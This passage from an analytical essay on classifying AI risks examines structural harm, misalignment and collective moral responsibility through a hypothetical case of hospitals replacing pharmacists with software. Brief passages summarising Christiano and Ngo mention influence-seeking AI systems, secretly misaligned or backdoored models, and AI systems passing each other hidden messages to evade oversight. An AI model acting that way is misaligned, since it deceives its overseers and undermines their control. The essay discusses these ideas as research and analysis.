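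The same may be true of the hospitals. Persuading one hospital to keep its pharmacists would mean making up the 2.9 units it gives up, and would protect only a small part of the pool. An insurer that paid every hospital more for keeping pharmacists could change all hundred decisions at once. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop Critch's idea, wrote in a comment under the name tkgilbert that the idea applies where roles and market structure explain an outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms does. He would ask, for instance, whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to gain control of their regulators.

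A robust process needs something that corrects deviations from its course. In the Production Web, competition does this, because slower producers lose business whichever job or industry automates first. Critch compared explaining the disaster through the agents and through the process to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. Someone focused on the agents would try to give each one a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone focused on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure and set up more cooperative ways of doing business. He thought both approaches were valuable and arguably necessary.

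He treated accidents in a similar way. In another of his stories, two countries each promise to destroy the other if it attacks, and a faulty warning system sets off a war. The war is both an accident and the result of an agent-agnostic process. Better warning systems would make it less likely, but the fault was so dangerous only because each country was threatening the other, and it hardly matters whether a machine or an obedient officer launches the weapons.

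The variations illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, because Critch decided how each one would end. Whether a real process would survive a change of participants is an empirical question, and some processes would not. In the fishery experiments, every model faced the same rules and incentives, but some groups kept the stock going for a full year and others used it up in the first month. Competition between companies may depend less on who takes part, because a market can force out companies that hold back, and the fishery had no such mechanism.

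### Would loyal advisers have warned their owners?

It is unclear whether the systems in the Production Web are obedient. Critch wrote that each company loosely aimed at "maximizing production", but that its true objectives were opaque results of its training. If those objectives differ from what the owners asked for, an inspector could in principle find the difference, and the disaster would be ordinary misalignment repeated in many companies. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks, retold the story with systems that learned their objectives by imitating human business leaders, who wanted some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. These systems are closer to doing what their owners wanted, or at least what the owners' behaviour suggested they wanted.

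Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned Critch's diagnosis in the discussion of the 2021 post. He thought the story depended largely on a failure to align individual systems, and that working on this problem was the most promising way to prevent such a disaster. The owners and board members are people, and none of them wants to run out of drinking water. An AI adviser that was truly loyal to a board member would explain to her what the company was doing, warn her while there was still time, and help her reach an agreement with the owners of other companies. If all the advisers stayed silent, one could reasonably suspect that something was wrong with them.

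Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a gradual disaster. In the first half, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, they reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, or raise people's wealth on paper without giving them more control over resources. The measurements improve quickly while people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want. In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and many of them might fail at once in a crisis.

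This disaster builds up slowly, involves a great many organisations and doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But DeepMind would count many of the systems in it as misaligned, because they pursue goals that differ from what their designers wanted. A slow harm with many contributors can therefore come from defective models as well as obedient ones, and finding out which kind is involved requires examining the models.

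The Production Web contains a partial answer to Christiano. In Critch's third version, people do notice the danger and appeal to their governments, but the governments find no way to stop the companies without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In Critch and Russell's summary, the decisive failure was that people could not agree on when to slow the technology down, or by how much. A loyal adviser can tell its owner the truth, but the owner still has to persuade others. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the advice comes early and the advisers are good at arranging agreements.

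The hospitals show when such advice would help. Suppose that each hospital has an honest and capable adviser that serves only that hospital.

In the threshold version, sharing information could be enough to prevent the harm. The advisers could exchange records of who has switched and work out that the sixtieth switch would close the last training course. The hospital next in line would then refuse to switch for its own sake.

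With even damage, a warning alone changes nothing. The adviser would have to report that its hospital gains by switching whatever the others do, even though all the hospitals will lose if they all switch. To help, the adviser would have to find enough other hospitals willing to keep their pharmacists, then draft a contract that penalises any hospital that leaves. Capable AI systems might make such contracts much easier to negotiate and enforce, which is a good reason to take Christiano's view seriously.

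If patients bear the damage, loyal advice makes matters worse. The adviser would correctly tell its hospital to switch, and might also help the hospitals resist regulation. Patients could have loyal advisers too, but even a patient who fully understands the problem has little power over a hundred hospitals. The pricing agents that avoided price wars served their firms well in much the same way, and customers paid higher prices as a result. Better tools for making agreements would also be available to groups of hospitals or firms like these.

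An adviser needs foresight as well as loyalty to serve its user well. The agents that drew on a shared electricity reserve were trying to keep their own users supplied, but they drained the reserve those users needed. More capable models may avoid such errors.

Some owners might also hear the warning and not care. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who is considering buying an AI system that plans business strategy. Whether his company thrives or struggles will depend on the system. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys it without hesitation, just as companies buy petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be catastrophic.

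Grace asks whether the eventual disaster is misuse, misalignment or accident. The AI systems end up devoting all resources to the nominal success of certain businesses, a strange goal of their own that looks like misalignment. But they got the chance only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which looks to her like misuse. Lawmakers may also have caused it by accident when they left such a decision to Bob. She concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that it makes little sense to trace it to the values of one or the other.

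She uses "misuse" more broadly than DeepMind does, because her term covers Bob, who wants a good business and not the harm that follows. But the example shows a gap in the argument that loyal advisers would prevent a disaster. They can do so only if their owners would mind the disaster enough to give something up, and the people who would suffer most in Bob's case are not yet born.

### Resistance from society

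The gradual scenarios all assume that people do not stop the process in time. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this assumption makes the scenarios unlikely. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account.

Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, as Jedlička summarises it, less severe harms gradually wear down political and economic systems until they can no longer absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These problems slowly converge and then set off an irreversible collapse. Rasmussen described a similar process on a single ferry, where people could weaken one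 defence after another without visible effect until the ship capsized. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead describes how people could permanently lose their influence without any moment of collapse.

Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios contain a great deal of positive feedback but no negative feedback. In positive feedback, a change leads to more of the same, as when companies turn wealth into political influence and then into more wealth. Negative feedback would slow the change down, but in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He attributes this to a habit of treating technology as the main cause of social change and people as its passive recipients. Real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology, and he expects them to do so over AI.

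He also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people might act on the expectation of powerful AI long before it arrives, and their reaction could change what follows. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by this kind of anticipation. Borrowing a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

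*Gradual Disempowerment* does include negative feedback, contrary to the charge that these accounts contain none. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and voting, all of which can slow a harmful change, but argue that AI would weaken each of them. They also argue that people would not necessarily notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. For example, people might use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from replacing them would be using their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

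The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. A strike works while employers still need workers, so early resistance could change the course of events, but the same resistance ten years later might achieve nothing. Jedlička's point about anticipation is a reason to expect some early resistance. The employees of AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 were reacting to an acceleration they feared was coming, although they asked for tools to slow development rather than a pause. Curl's maintainers, overwhelmed by worthless reports, reacted even more directly by ending the payments that had attracted those reports.

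But both groups were close to the problem. In the hospitals' region, patients would notice lower costs and accurate prescriptions for years. Pharmacists would feel the loss first, since their bargaining power falls with every switch. If wages rise early in automation, as in the simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, many workers would have little reason to protest while protest could still work.

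Opposition would not guarantee a good outcome either. Jedlička expects that paths may branch, reverse or change abruptly, and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from AI itself. His historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, show that societies have redirected technologies before, but not how likely they are to do so with AI. His criticism is a good reason to distrust any single forecast of steady decline, but a weaker objection to the claim that decline is possible even if every AI system obeys its owner.

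### What each sense lets people do

The narrow sense of misalignment gives an inspector something definite to look for. She can report that a model favours answers its raters liked, trace the fault to its training, and test whether a repair worked. She can also clear a model, which matters to a developer whose product the public wrongly blames for a harm. But if the cause lies outside every model, a hospital could cite her clean report as evidence that dismissing the pharmacists was safe, although she never examined that decision.

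The broad sense of misalignment covers that decision and its consequences. In this sense, a region's health care can be called misaligned if it no longer serves its patients as well as it did, even though the software, the hospitals and the insurers all do what they are supposed to do. But calling the region misaligned doesn't identify a part that someone could repair, or give a reason to choose between possible remedies such as a contract between hospitals, a payment from insurers or a public training scheme.

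The test also needs a standard that people set in advance, or any disappointing outcome could count as misalignment, as Großmann warned. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Possible indicators include the share of national income that goes to wages and the number of pharmacists able to take over from the software. Both measure how much a system still depends on people, which is easier to measure than whether it gives them what they want. A region could keep many pharmacists and still treat its patients badly, or it might lose all its pharmacists without ever having a failure.

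A claim of misalignment in the broad sense is therefore most useful when it names the system and the people it fails. Patients, hospitals and regulators can check and dispute the claim that "these hospitals' staffing decisions no longer serve their patients", but they have much less to investigate in the claim that "AI is misaligned with society".

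## Structural risk as a fourth category, and other published classifications

Nobody intended the hospitals' loss, and every copy of their software could pass inspection. Some researchers call this kind of harm structural because it comes from the incentives and circumstances under which people make decisions. To test for it, they propose comparing what happened with what would have happened if one party had acted differently.

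### Two versions of the test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk in 2019. They wrote that in many situations the level of risk would "basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues defined a structural harm as one that arises from the interactions of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

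The 2019 version is about a level of risk, which people can estimate in advance and one change might lower slightly, while the 2025 version is about a particular harm, which one change either would or would not have prevented.

If all hundred hospitals switch and every switch does equal damage, the result is structural in both versions, because one hospital that kept its pharmacists would only have reduced the damage from 1,000 units to 990. But this assumes the damage is a single harm. Someone could also describe it as a hundred harms of 10 units, each of which one hospital could have prevented by itself, and none of them would be structural by DeepMind's definition. The definition includes no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

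The 2019 version instead has a vague limit, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say how many hospitals there would have to be for the damage to count as "basically unchanged" when one of them changes. With only two hospitals, one change would halve the damage, so the phrase clearly wouldn't apply.

### A label that latecomers can change

In the threshold version, the pool of pharmacists collapses when the sixtieth hospital switches. If no others follow, the harm is not structural by DeepMind's definition, because any one of the sixty could have saved the pool by not switching. If one more hospital switches, two would have had to hold back to save it. If all hundred switch, forty-one would have had to hold back, and the harm clearly meets the definition.

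In each case, the first sixty hospitals do the same thing for the same reasons, and the region loses the same pool. The later switches do no further damage but change the classification, so an inquiry that reported the day after the collapse could classify it differently from one that reported five years later.

This makes some sense if the aim is to find out how people could have prevented the loss. When forty more hospitals are waiting to switch, one hospital's decision to hold back only delays the collapse until the next one switches. But the number of hospitals still waiting doesn't explain why the first sixty switched, so it is a poor basis for classifying the harm.

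The 2019 version is more stable because it depends on the risk before the outcome is known. Suppose a hospital thinks that any number of its ninety-nine neighbours, from none to all, is equally likely to switch. If it switches too, the pool collapses when at least fifty-nine neighbours switch, a 41% chance. If it keeps its pharmacists, the pool collapses when at least sixty do, a 40% chance. The hospital's decision to switch therefore raises the risk by only one percentage point, whether sixty or a hundred hospitals eventually switch.

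Even so, one percentage point is not negligible, because its average cost to the region is more than the hospital saves by switching.

### Who counts as one party

DeepMind's definition refers to one person's behaviour, but organisations often decide by vote. If a company's nine directors unanimously approve a plan to dump chemicals in a river, no single director could have stopped it by voting against it. Few people would call the pollution structural, so the test has to treat the company as one party.

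Once organisations count as parties, the hospitals' suppliers count too. A software company that supplied forty-one of the hundred hospitals could have prevented the collapse by refusing to sell to them, as long as they couldn't buy elsewhere. If ten companies supplied ten hospitals each, no single company could have prevented it. The loss therefore passes the test only in the second market, even though the hospitals behave identically in both.

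A regulator could also have prevented the collapse by allowing only fifty-nine hospitals to switch. If regulators always count as parties, hardly any harm within one country is structural, because a powerful enough government could have forbidden the conduct that caused it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat laws and institutions as ways to change the structure. They point out that legislatures, agencies and courts can do this within a country, but no comparable authority exists above countries. Treating a regulator differently from a hospital is reasonable because a regulator can change what every hospital gains by switching. But regulators respond to incentives too. In the Production Web story, strict countries had to relax their rules or lose influence, so each government was in much the same position as a hospital.

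The word "structural" is therefore more informative when people also name the parties who could have prevented the harm, as in "Forty-one hospitals or one regulator could have prevented this."

### Two poisoners, and the conditions on intent and time

Some plainly deliberate harms also pass the test. If two people independently put a lethal dose of poison in the same man's drink, changing only one person's behaviour would not save him, because the other dose would still kill him.

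Shah and colleagues add two conditions that help with such cases. A harm is structural only if no human or AI system intends it and its causes last long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The first condition excludes the poisoning case because the poisoners intend the harm, and the second excludes the flash crash because it took only minutes.

The condition on intent excludes too much if it applies to every participant. Suppose ninety-nine hospitals switch to save money and one switches because it wants its neighbours to fail. The condition would exclude this case because one hospital intends the harm, even though the pool would have collapsed even if that hospital had not switched. A better condition would be that the harm would have happened even if nobody had intended it. The hospitals would meet this condition, and the poisoners would still fail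 it.

Carelessness is harder to exclude. Two factories might each leak enough chemicals over ten years to kill all the fish in a river. Neither intends this, both have time to stop, and repairs at one would not save the fish, but this looks like two ordinary cases of negligence. The definition excludes it only if "multi-agent dynamics" means that the parties influence one another or respond to a shared pressure. The label would fit much better if the factories competed on price and neither could afford repairs unless the other made them too.

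| Case | Could one party have prevented the harm? | Did anyone intend it? | Was there time to counteract it? | Structural under DeepMind's full description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred hospitals switch, with a threshold at sixty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly sixty switch | Yes, any of the sixty | No | Yes | No |
| A hundred switch, and a regulator counts as a party | Yes, the regulator | No | Yes | No |
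| A hundred switch, one of them out of malice | No | Yes, one hospital | Yes | No, if we read the condition on intent literally |
| Two poisoners | No | Yes, both | No | No |
| Two careless factories that ignore each other | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

The added conditions handle the poisoners case, but the label can still change when latecomers join or a regulator counts as a party. Those problems come from the counterfactual test itself.

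### Structure as a way of looking at any risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly avoided these problems because they proposed a structural perspective rather than trying to define a class of risks. People could use it alongside the misuse and accident perspectives to ask how AI changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI.

They use nuclear deterrence to illustrate how AI can affect incentives. A country is less likely to attack if its opponent can still strike back. AI might help countries track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. A government that feared losing its weapons would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, but a list of AI accidents and misuses would leave the war out if no AI systems were used in it.

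Incentives can also shape how AI is used. The US defence official Bob Work thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Military planners may know that such weapons are prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without them. Better engineering could make each weapon safer but would not remove the reason for using it.

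The structural perspective is useful even when someone has behaved badly. Curl's maintainers banned people who reported flaws in bad faith, but they also removed the payments that had attracted them. Someone who classified the episode only as misuse might have kept looking for better ways to ban people.

If structure is a perspective, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Krueger's view that most existential risk from AI is structural would have to be restated as a claim about how much the risk would fall if incentives changed. Shares measured this way need not add up to 100%. Suppose a company that tests self-driving cars has a 10% chance of a fatal crash in a given year. Better software alone would lower this to 4%, and less pressure on its engineers alone would lower it to 3%. The software then accounts for 60% of the risk and the pressure for 70%. These shares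 total more than 100% because some crashes would require both the worse software and the greater pressure.

Dividing up an organisation's work is harder if structural risk is a perspective on every risk than if it is a separate category. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside in their plan and call them a much bigger category than the others. A developer that sees structure in every risk cannot set it aside so easily, because competition may also affect how carefully the developer guards against misuse and misalignment. There is also no obvious way to compare the sizes of the categories, because they overlap and nobody has counted what belongs to each.

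The term "structural" can still apply to a risk when incentives are the most important thing to change. The hospital case would qualify, because there is no malicious user to stop and no faulty system to repair. The category's border would be vague, but the classification would not depend on whether the sixty-first hospital had switched.

### Sorting harm by accountability

*TASRA* sorts harms to society by who is accountable for the technology and what its creators expected. Critch and Russell used a decision tree, similar to the fault trees safety engineers draw to check that they have covered every possible failure.

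| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Do its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected |
| Do they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4, wilful indifference |
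| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5, criminal weaponization |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponization. Every possible harm therefore has a place, but Critch and Russell admit that this proves little, because sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm and would be useless. They judge a classification by whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

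The main examples of Type 1 are the Production Web and a shorter story about a program that makes predictions about people from public information. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and it directs them to the unemployed. News of the arrests then makes the program's predictions about those people even more unfavorable. Each employer may think it is being prudent, and even if one treats an applicant fairly, the applicant still faces all the others.

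The hospitals are harder to classify than this story because the tree is ambiguous about whose accountability matters. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as covering cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for a technology's "creation or use", but the other types concern its creators. If we look at use, the hospitals belong in Type 1, since no hospital is accountable for what all hundred did. If we look at creation and one company made the software, the type depends on what that company expected. The loss is Type 2 if the company expected only a few customers, Type 3 if it expected many but did not foresee the loss of pharmacists, and Type 4 if it foresaw the loss and sold the software anyway.

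The types suggest different remedies. For Type 2, *TASRA* describes an advice bot that does well in a six-month trial and then attracts over half of all people in their twenties. It often advises users to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. The trial had not included whole groups of friends. Such groups now find that they are all thinking of leaving their jobs or courses, and many leave together. A ten-hospital trial of the checking software would have the same weakness, because the harm appears only when many hospitals use it.

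Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems to be sensitive to scale. A bot's suggestion to have lunch in Central Park may be pleasant for one person, but creates a terrible crowd if a million copies make it. They propose that each copy should know roughly how many others are running and usually act more cautiously as the number grows. The hospitals' software could apply this by warning customers once fifty hospitals had dismissed their pharmacists. Developers could then address a harm that inspecting a single copy would not reveal. However, competing suppliers would have to share their numbers, and if the damage were spread evenly, a hospital could still gain by switching despite the warning.

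For Type 1, Critch and Russell suggest institutions that can observe the combined behaviour of algorithms around the world. They liken this to food regulation, which protects people from small amounts of lead that nobody could notice in a single meal. A body overseeing the hospitals could be much smaller, since it would need only a regional count of pharmacists and the power to act on it.

Critch and Russell's Type 4, wilful indifference, covers creators who allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. A hospital that knows its switch will harm its neighbours behaves similarly, but it did not create the software, so the tree has no clear place for its indifference.

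### The MIT repository and other classifications

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines many earlier classifications into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By March 2025, the database held 1,612 risks from 65 sources. The team found it hard to fit broad labels such as "diffusion of responsibility" and narrower ones such as "noisy training data" into one scheme, so they sorted the risks both by cause and by subject.

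The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. Each question also allows the answer "other". The hospitals' loss would normally count as human, unintentional and after release, since it came from staffing decisions whose result the hospitals did not expect.

This could change if a hospital expected to harm its neighbours. In the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", so the hospital would have caused the harm intentionally even if it only wanted to save money. DeepMind and the Model Penal Code would both distinguish expecting a harm from wanting it. The loss could therefore be intentional in the MIT repository and still meet DeepMind's condition that nobody intends a structural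 harm.

None of the three questions is about how many parties caused the harm. One hospital that carelessly switched off an alarm and a hundred hospitals that together exhausted a profession would both count as human, unintentional and after release. The answer "other" does not distinguish harms caused by many parties, because it also covers vague descriptions. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, and 31% of the risks had no clear statement about intent.

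The classification by subject has twenty-four narrower groups, and several nearly fit the hospitals' case. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between AI developers or states, but the hospitals are not developers. "Multi-agent risks" covers problems that arise when AI agents interact, but the hospitals' software does not interact. "Overreliance and unsafe use" fits better, because the hospitals depend on a system that may fail when they need it. However, that group mainly concerns users who trust an AI system too much, and each hospital had a reasonable plan to hire pharmacists if the system went down.

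The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, so the hospitals fit most easily there.

| Scheme | Where the loss of the pharmacists belongs | Reason | What could move it |
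|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's four areas | Structural risk | No hospital could have prevented it alone, nobody wanted it, and it took years | Exactly sixty hospitals switch, or a regulator counts as a party |
| TASRA's accountability tree | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Nobody is accountable for the hospitals' combined use of the software | One supplier is accountable, which leads to Type 2, 3 or 4 |
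| International AI Safety Report | Systemic risk | There was no malicious user and no malfunction | The software fails everywhere at once and patients come to harm |
| MIT repository, by cause | Human, unintentional, after release | Staffing decisions had an unexpected result | The hospitals expected the result, which makes it intentional |
| MIT repository, by subject | Overreliance and unsafe use | Hospitals depend on software that may fail in an emergency | A source presents it mainly as a loss of good jobs |

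Treating "structural", "systemic" and "diffusion of responsibility" as synonyms would hide these differences. For example, *TASRA* classifies the flash crash as Type 1, because programs from many companies interacted and no company was primarily responsible. Under DeepMind's condition on time, the same event is not a structural risk.

*No One to Blame* (2026) classifies the ways in which accountability for AI fails, not the harms. One of its nine categories covers organisations in which so many teams and levels of management share responsibility that nobody can identify a single person who must answer for the result. It also describes AI agents that create further agents or train one another, so that the chain of accountability keeps changing. The hospitals' problem is different because each can easily identify who decided to dismiss its pharmacists, but nobody had the job of looking after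 the regional pool.

### A proposal to merge misuse and misalignment

While the schemes above add categories, Ngo (2024), in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed removing the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Drawing on research he had done at OpenAI, he argued that the two will look increasingly alike as AI systems become agents. A person who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something harmful by itself, and a misaligned agent might do the same thing without being told. The two cases differ in who had the idea, but may be almost identical after that.

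Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps as well. Developers can use much of the same equipment to monitor users and AI systems. Finding an input that makes a secretly misaligned model change its behaviour is about as difficult as finding one that activates a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker has built into a model. AI systems that pass each other hidden messages pose much the same problem as people who use clever prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

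He argues that the actor's identity matters more for governance than the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Terrorists and states could both misuse AI, for example, but the two threats could lead to opposite policies. If terrorists are the main danger, free access to AI models is a risk because it could help them build biological weapons. If states are the main danger, free access may help everyone else defend themselves, since states will have powerful models anyway.

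He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that is trying to take power illegitimately. He says that in most cases outsiders would not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge. This could work well for defence, but it would be less helpful after the harm, when a court would want to know whether a person gave the order.

The hospitals are not a misaligned coalition, because they aren't trying to take power and don't act together. Even if they formed an association to lobby against regulation, the lobbying might be lawful. A company that gained control of an industry through ordinary sales would also fall outside the definition unless it did something illegitimate. Ngo's proposal may simplify the response to hostile groups, but it leaves out most of the harms that the structural category was meant to include.

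### How experts rated these risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the twenty-four groups in the MIT repository. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts considered one future in which companies and governments continued as before and another in which they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

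| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe if practices continue | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity. Yet competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of the entries in the MIT repository, so how often people list a risk is weak evidence of how dangerous experts think it is.

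When the experts estimated a large fall for competitive dynamics, they were imagining efforts by companies and governments generally, which assumes away much of the difficulty of getting them to act together. The result therefore doesn't suggest that structural risks are fairly easy to reduce, or that one developer could achieve the same reduction alone. Saeri and colleagues also warn that risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall, and that different experts may have imagined different policies.

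The experts gave eighteen of the twenty-four risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These percentages add up to at least 180%, so they are not shares of a total. It is hard to say what share of AI risk is structural because the same disaster could fit more than one group. For example, a race between developers could lead to the release of a dangerous system that someone then used for a cyberattack, and that disaster could fit three groups.

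Overreliance, the risk group closest to the hospital case, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that some risks outside their own fields may have come to mind more easily. They also note that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic result of gradual social change. The low severity rating is therefore weak evidence that slow losses of skill are harmless.

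The estimates may also be too high overall. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no track record of accurate forecasting, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. People who agree to take part in such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

The experts thought that users and the wider public were most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies were most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it. They also warn that the competitive pressure behind the developers' race could lead developers to push for weaker rules, so that developers and regulators fail together.

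The experts surveyed gave each party a single rating for responsibility, which combined its duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. In the hospital example, the hospitals caused the loss, but a regulator was better able to prevent it, so a high rating for regulators might not mean that the experts would excuse the hospitals.

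## Moral responsibility when no single contribution makes a difference

Suppose that all hundred hospitals have switched and the pool of pharmacists collapsed at the sixtieth switch. A patient who is harmed in the next failure asks one hospital's manager why she dismissed her pharmacists. The manager replies that the pool would have collapsed whatever she did, so her decision harmed nobody and she did nothing wrong. She has her facts right, and the other ninety-nine managers can truthfully say the same. Yet together they cost the region 1,000 units in order to save 300.

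People can use the same argument about voting, driving or buying cheap clothes. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes two ways to resist it. One is to show that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. The other is to accept that it makes none and find a different reason against the act.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known counterexample. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers had one victim each. Every torturer turned a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, the victim ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each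 torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds a little to the pain of each of a thousand people, and the total is as much as he once inflicted on one person. Parfit believes this, but he knows that many people do not, so he prefers to rely on what the torturers do together. He argues that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong "because it is one of a set of acts that together harm other ...". He supports this with a simpler case: two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd.

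The case of the hospitals with even damage doesn't require this principle. It resembles another of Parfit's cases, in which many fishermen share a large lake. Each fisherman who doesn't restrict his catch gains some fish but lowers the total catch by much more than he gains, though the loss to any other fisherman is trivial. Because the fishermen think trivial effects don't count, they can't feed their children. Parfit's remedy is to add up the effects. A hospital's switch costs its neighbours more than three times what it saves, so its manager cannot say that she made no difference.

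When harm occurs only past a threshold, a contributor can say that her own action made no difference. Parfit shows that holding her answerable for an equal share of the loss, here a hundredth or 10 units, is a bad guide to action. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, which would make her share of the rescue twenty lives, or go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If she went by shares, she would join the four, who don't need her help, and the ten people would die.

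Parfit's own principle needs a rule for deciding which acts belong to the harmful set. He proposes counting the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This rule includes both gunmen and excludes bystanders. But forty-one of the hundred hospitals would have had to hold back to prevent the harm, and any forty-one would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group.

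Parfit judges such cases by what people had reason to believe. Suppose a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in a desert. A latecomer who finds the cart full has no reason to add her pint. If she adds it anyway, nobody's pint was necessary, but the others still had good reason to give theirs because they didn't know she was coming. Parfit states this rule only for benefits. If it also holds for harms, a hospital that thought the pool might survive should have kept its pharmacists, while the eightieth hospital, which knew the pool was gone, had no such reason to keep them.

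Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted that his detailed rules excluded the very acts he wanted to condemn. She also thinks the manager has an obvious reply to the basic principle, which is to ask why her decision should count as part of the set that caused the harm if it made no difference to that harm.

### Kagan's expected-effect calculation

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to answer the argument by looking only at what a single act might do. He wants to defend consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether we should do it. In his main example, a grocer orders another 25 chickens from a factory farm whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer has one chance in 25 of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one chicken to suffer.

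Whether a customer could have prevented the new order depends on how many others buy a chicken, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 26 people buy one, none of them could have prevented it, not even the twenty-fifth, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead.

The expected harm from one hospital's switch therefore depends on how likely it is that exactly fifty-nine others will switch. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 100, which gives the expected loss to the region of 7 units worked out earlier. In Kagan's general formula, if *n* people act, and their acts together do good worth *g* and harm worth *B* (a negative number), each act has an expected value of *g*/*n* + *B*/*n*. For the hospitals, that is 300/100 − 1,000/100, or a gain of 3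 minus an expected harm of 10. The manager should therefore have kept her pharmacists, even though her switching probably made no difference.

A small chance of making a difference is no excuse. Parfit made this point about voting, citing an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. But the result affects two hundred million people (the population he assumes), so voting is worthwhile if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit more than half as large as the burden of voting.

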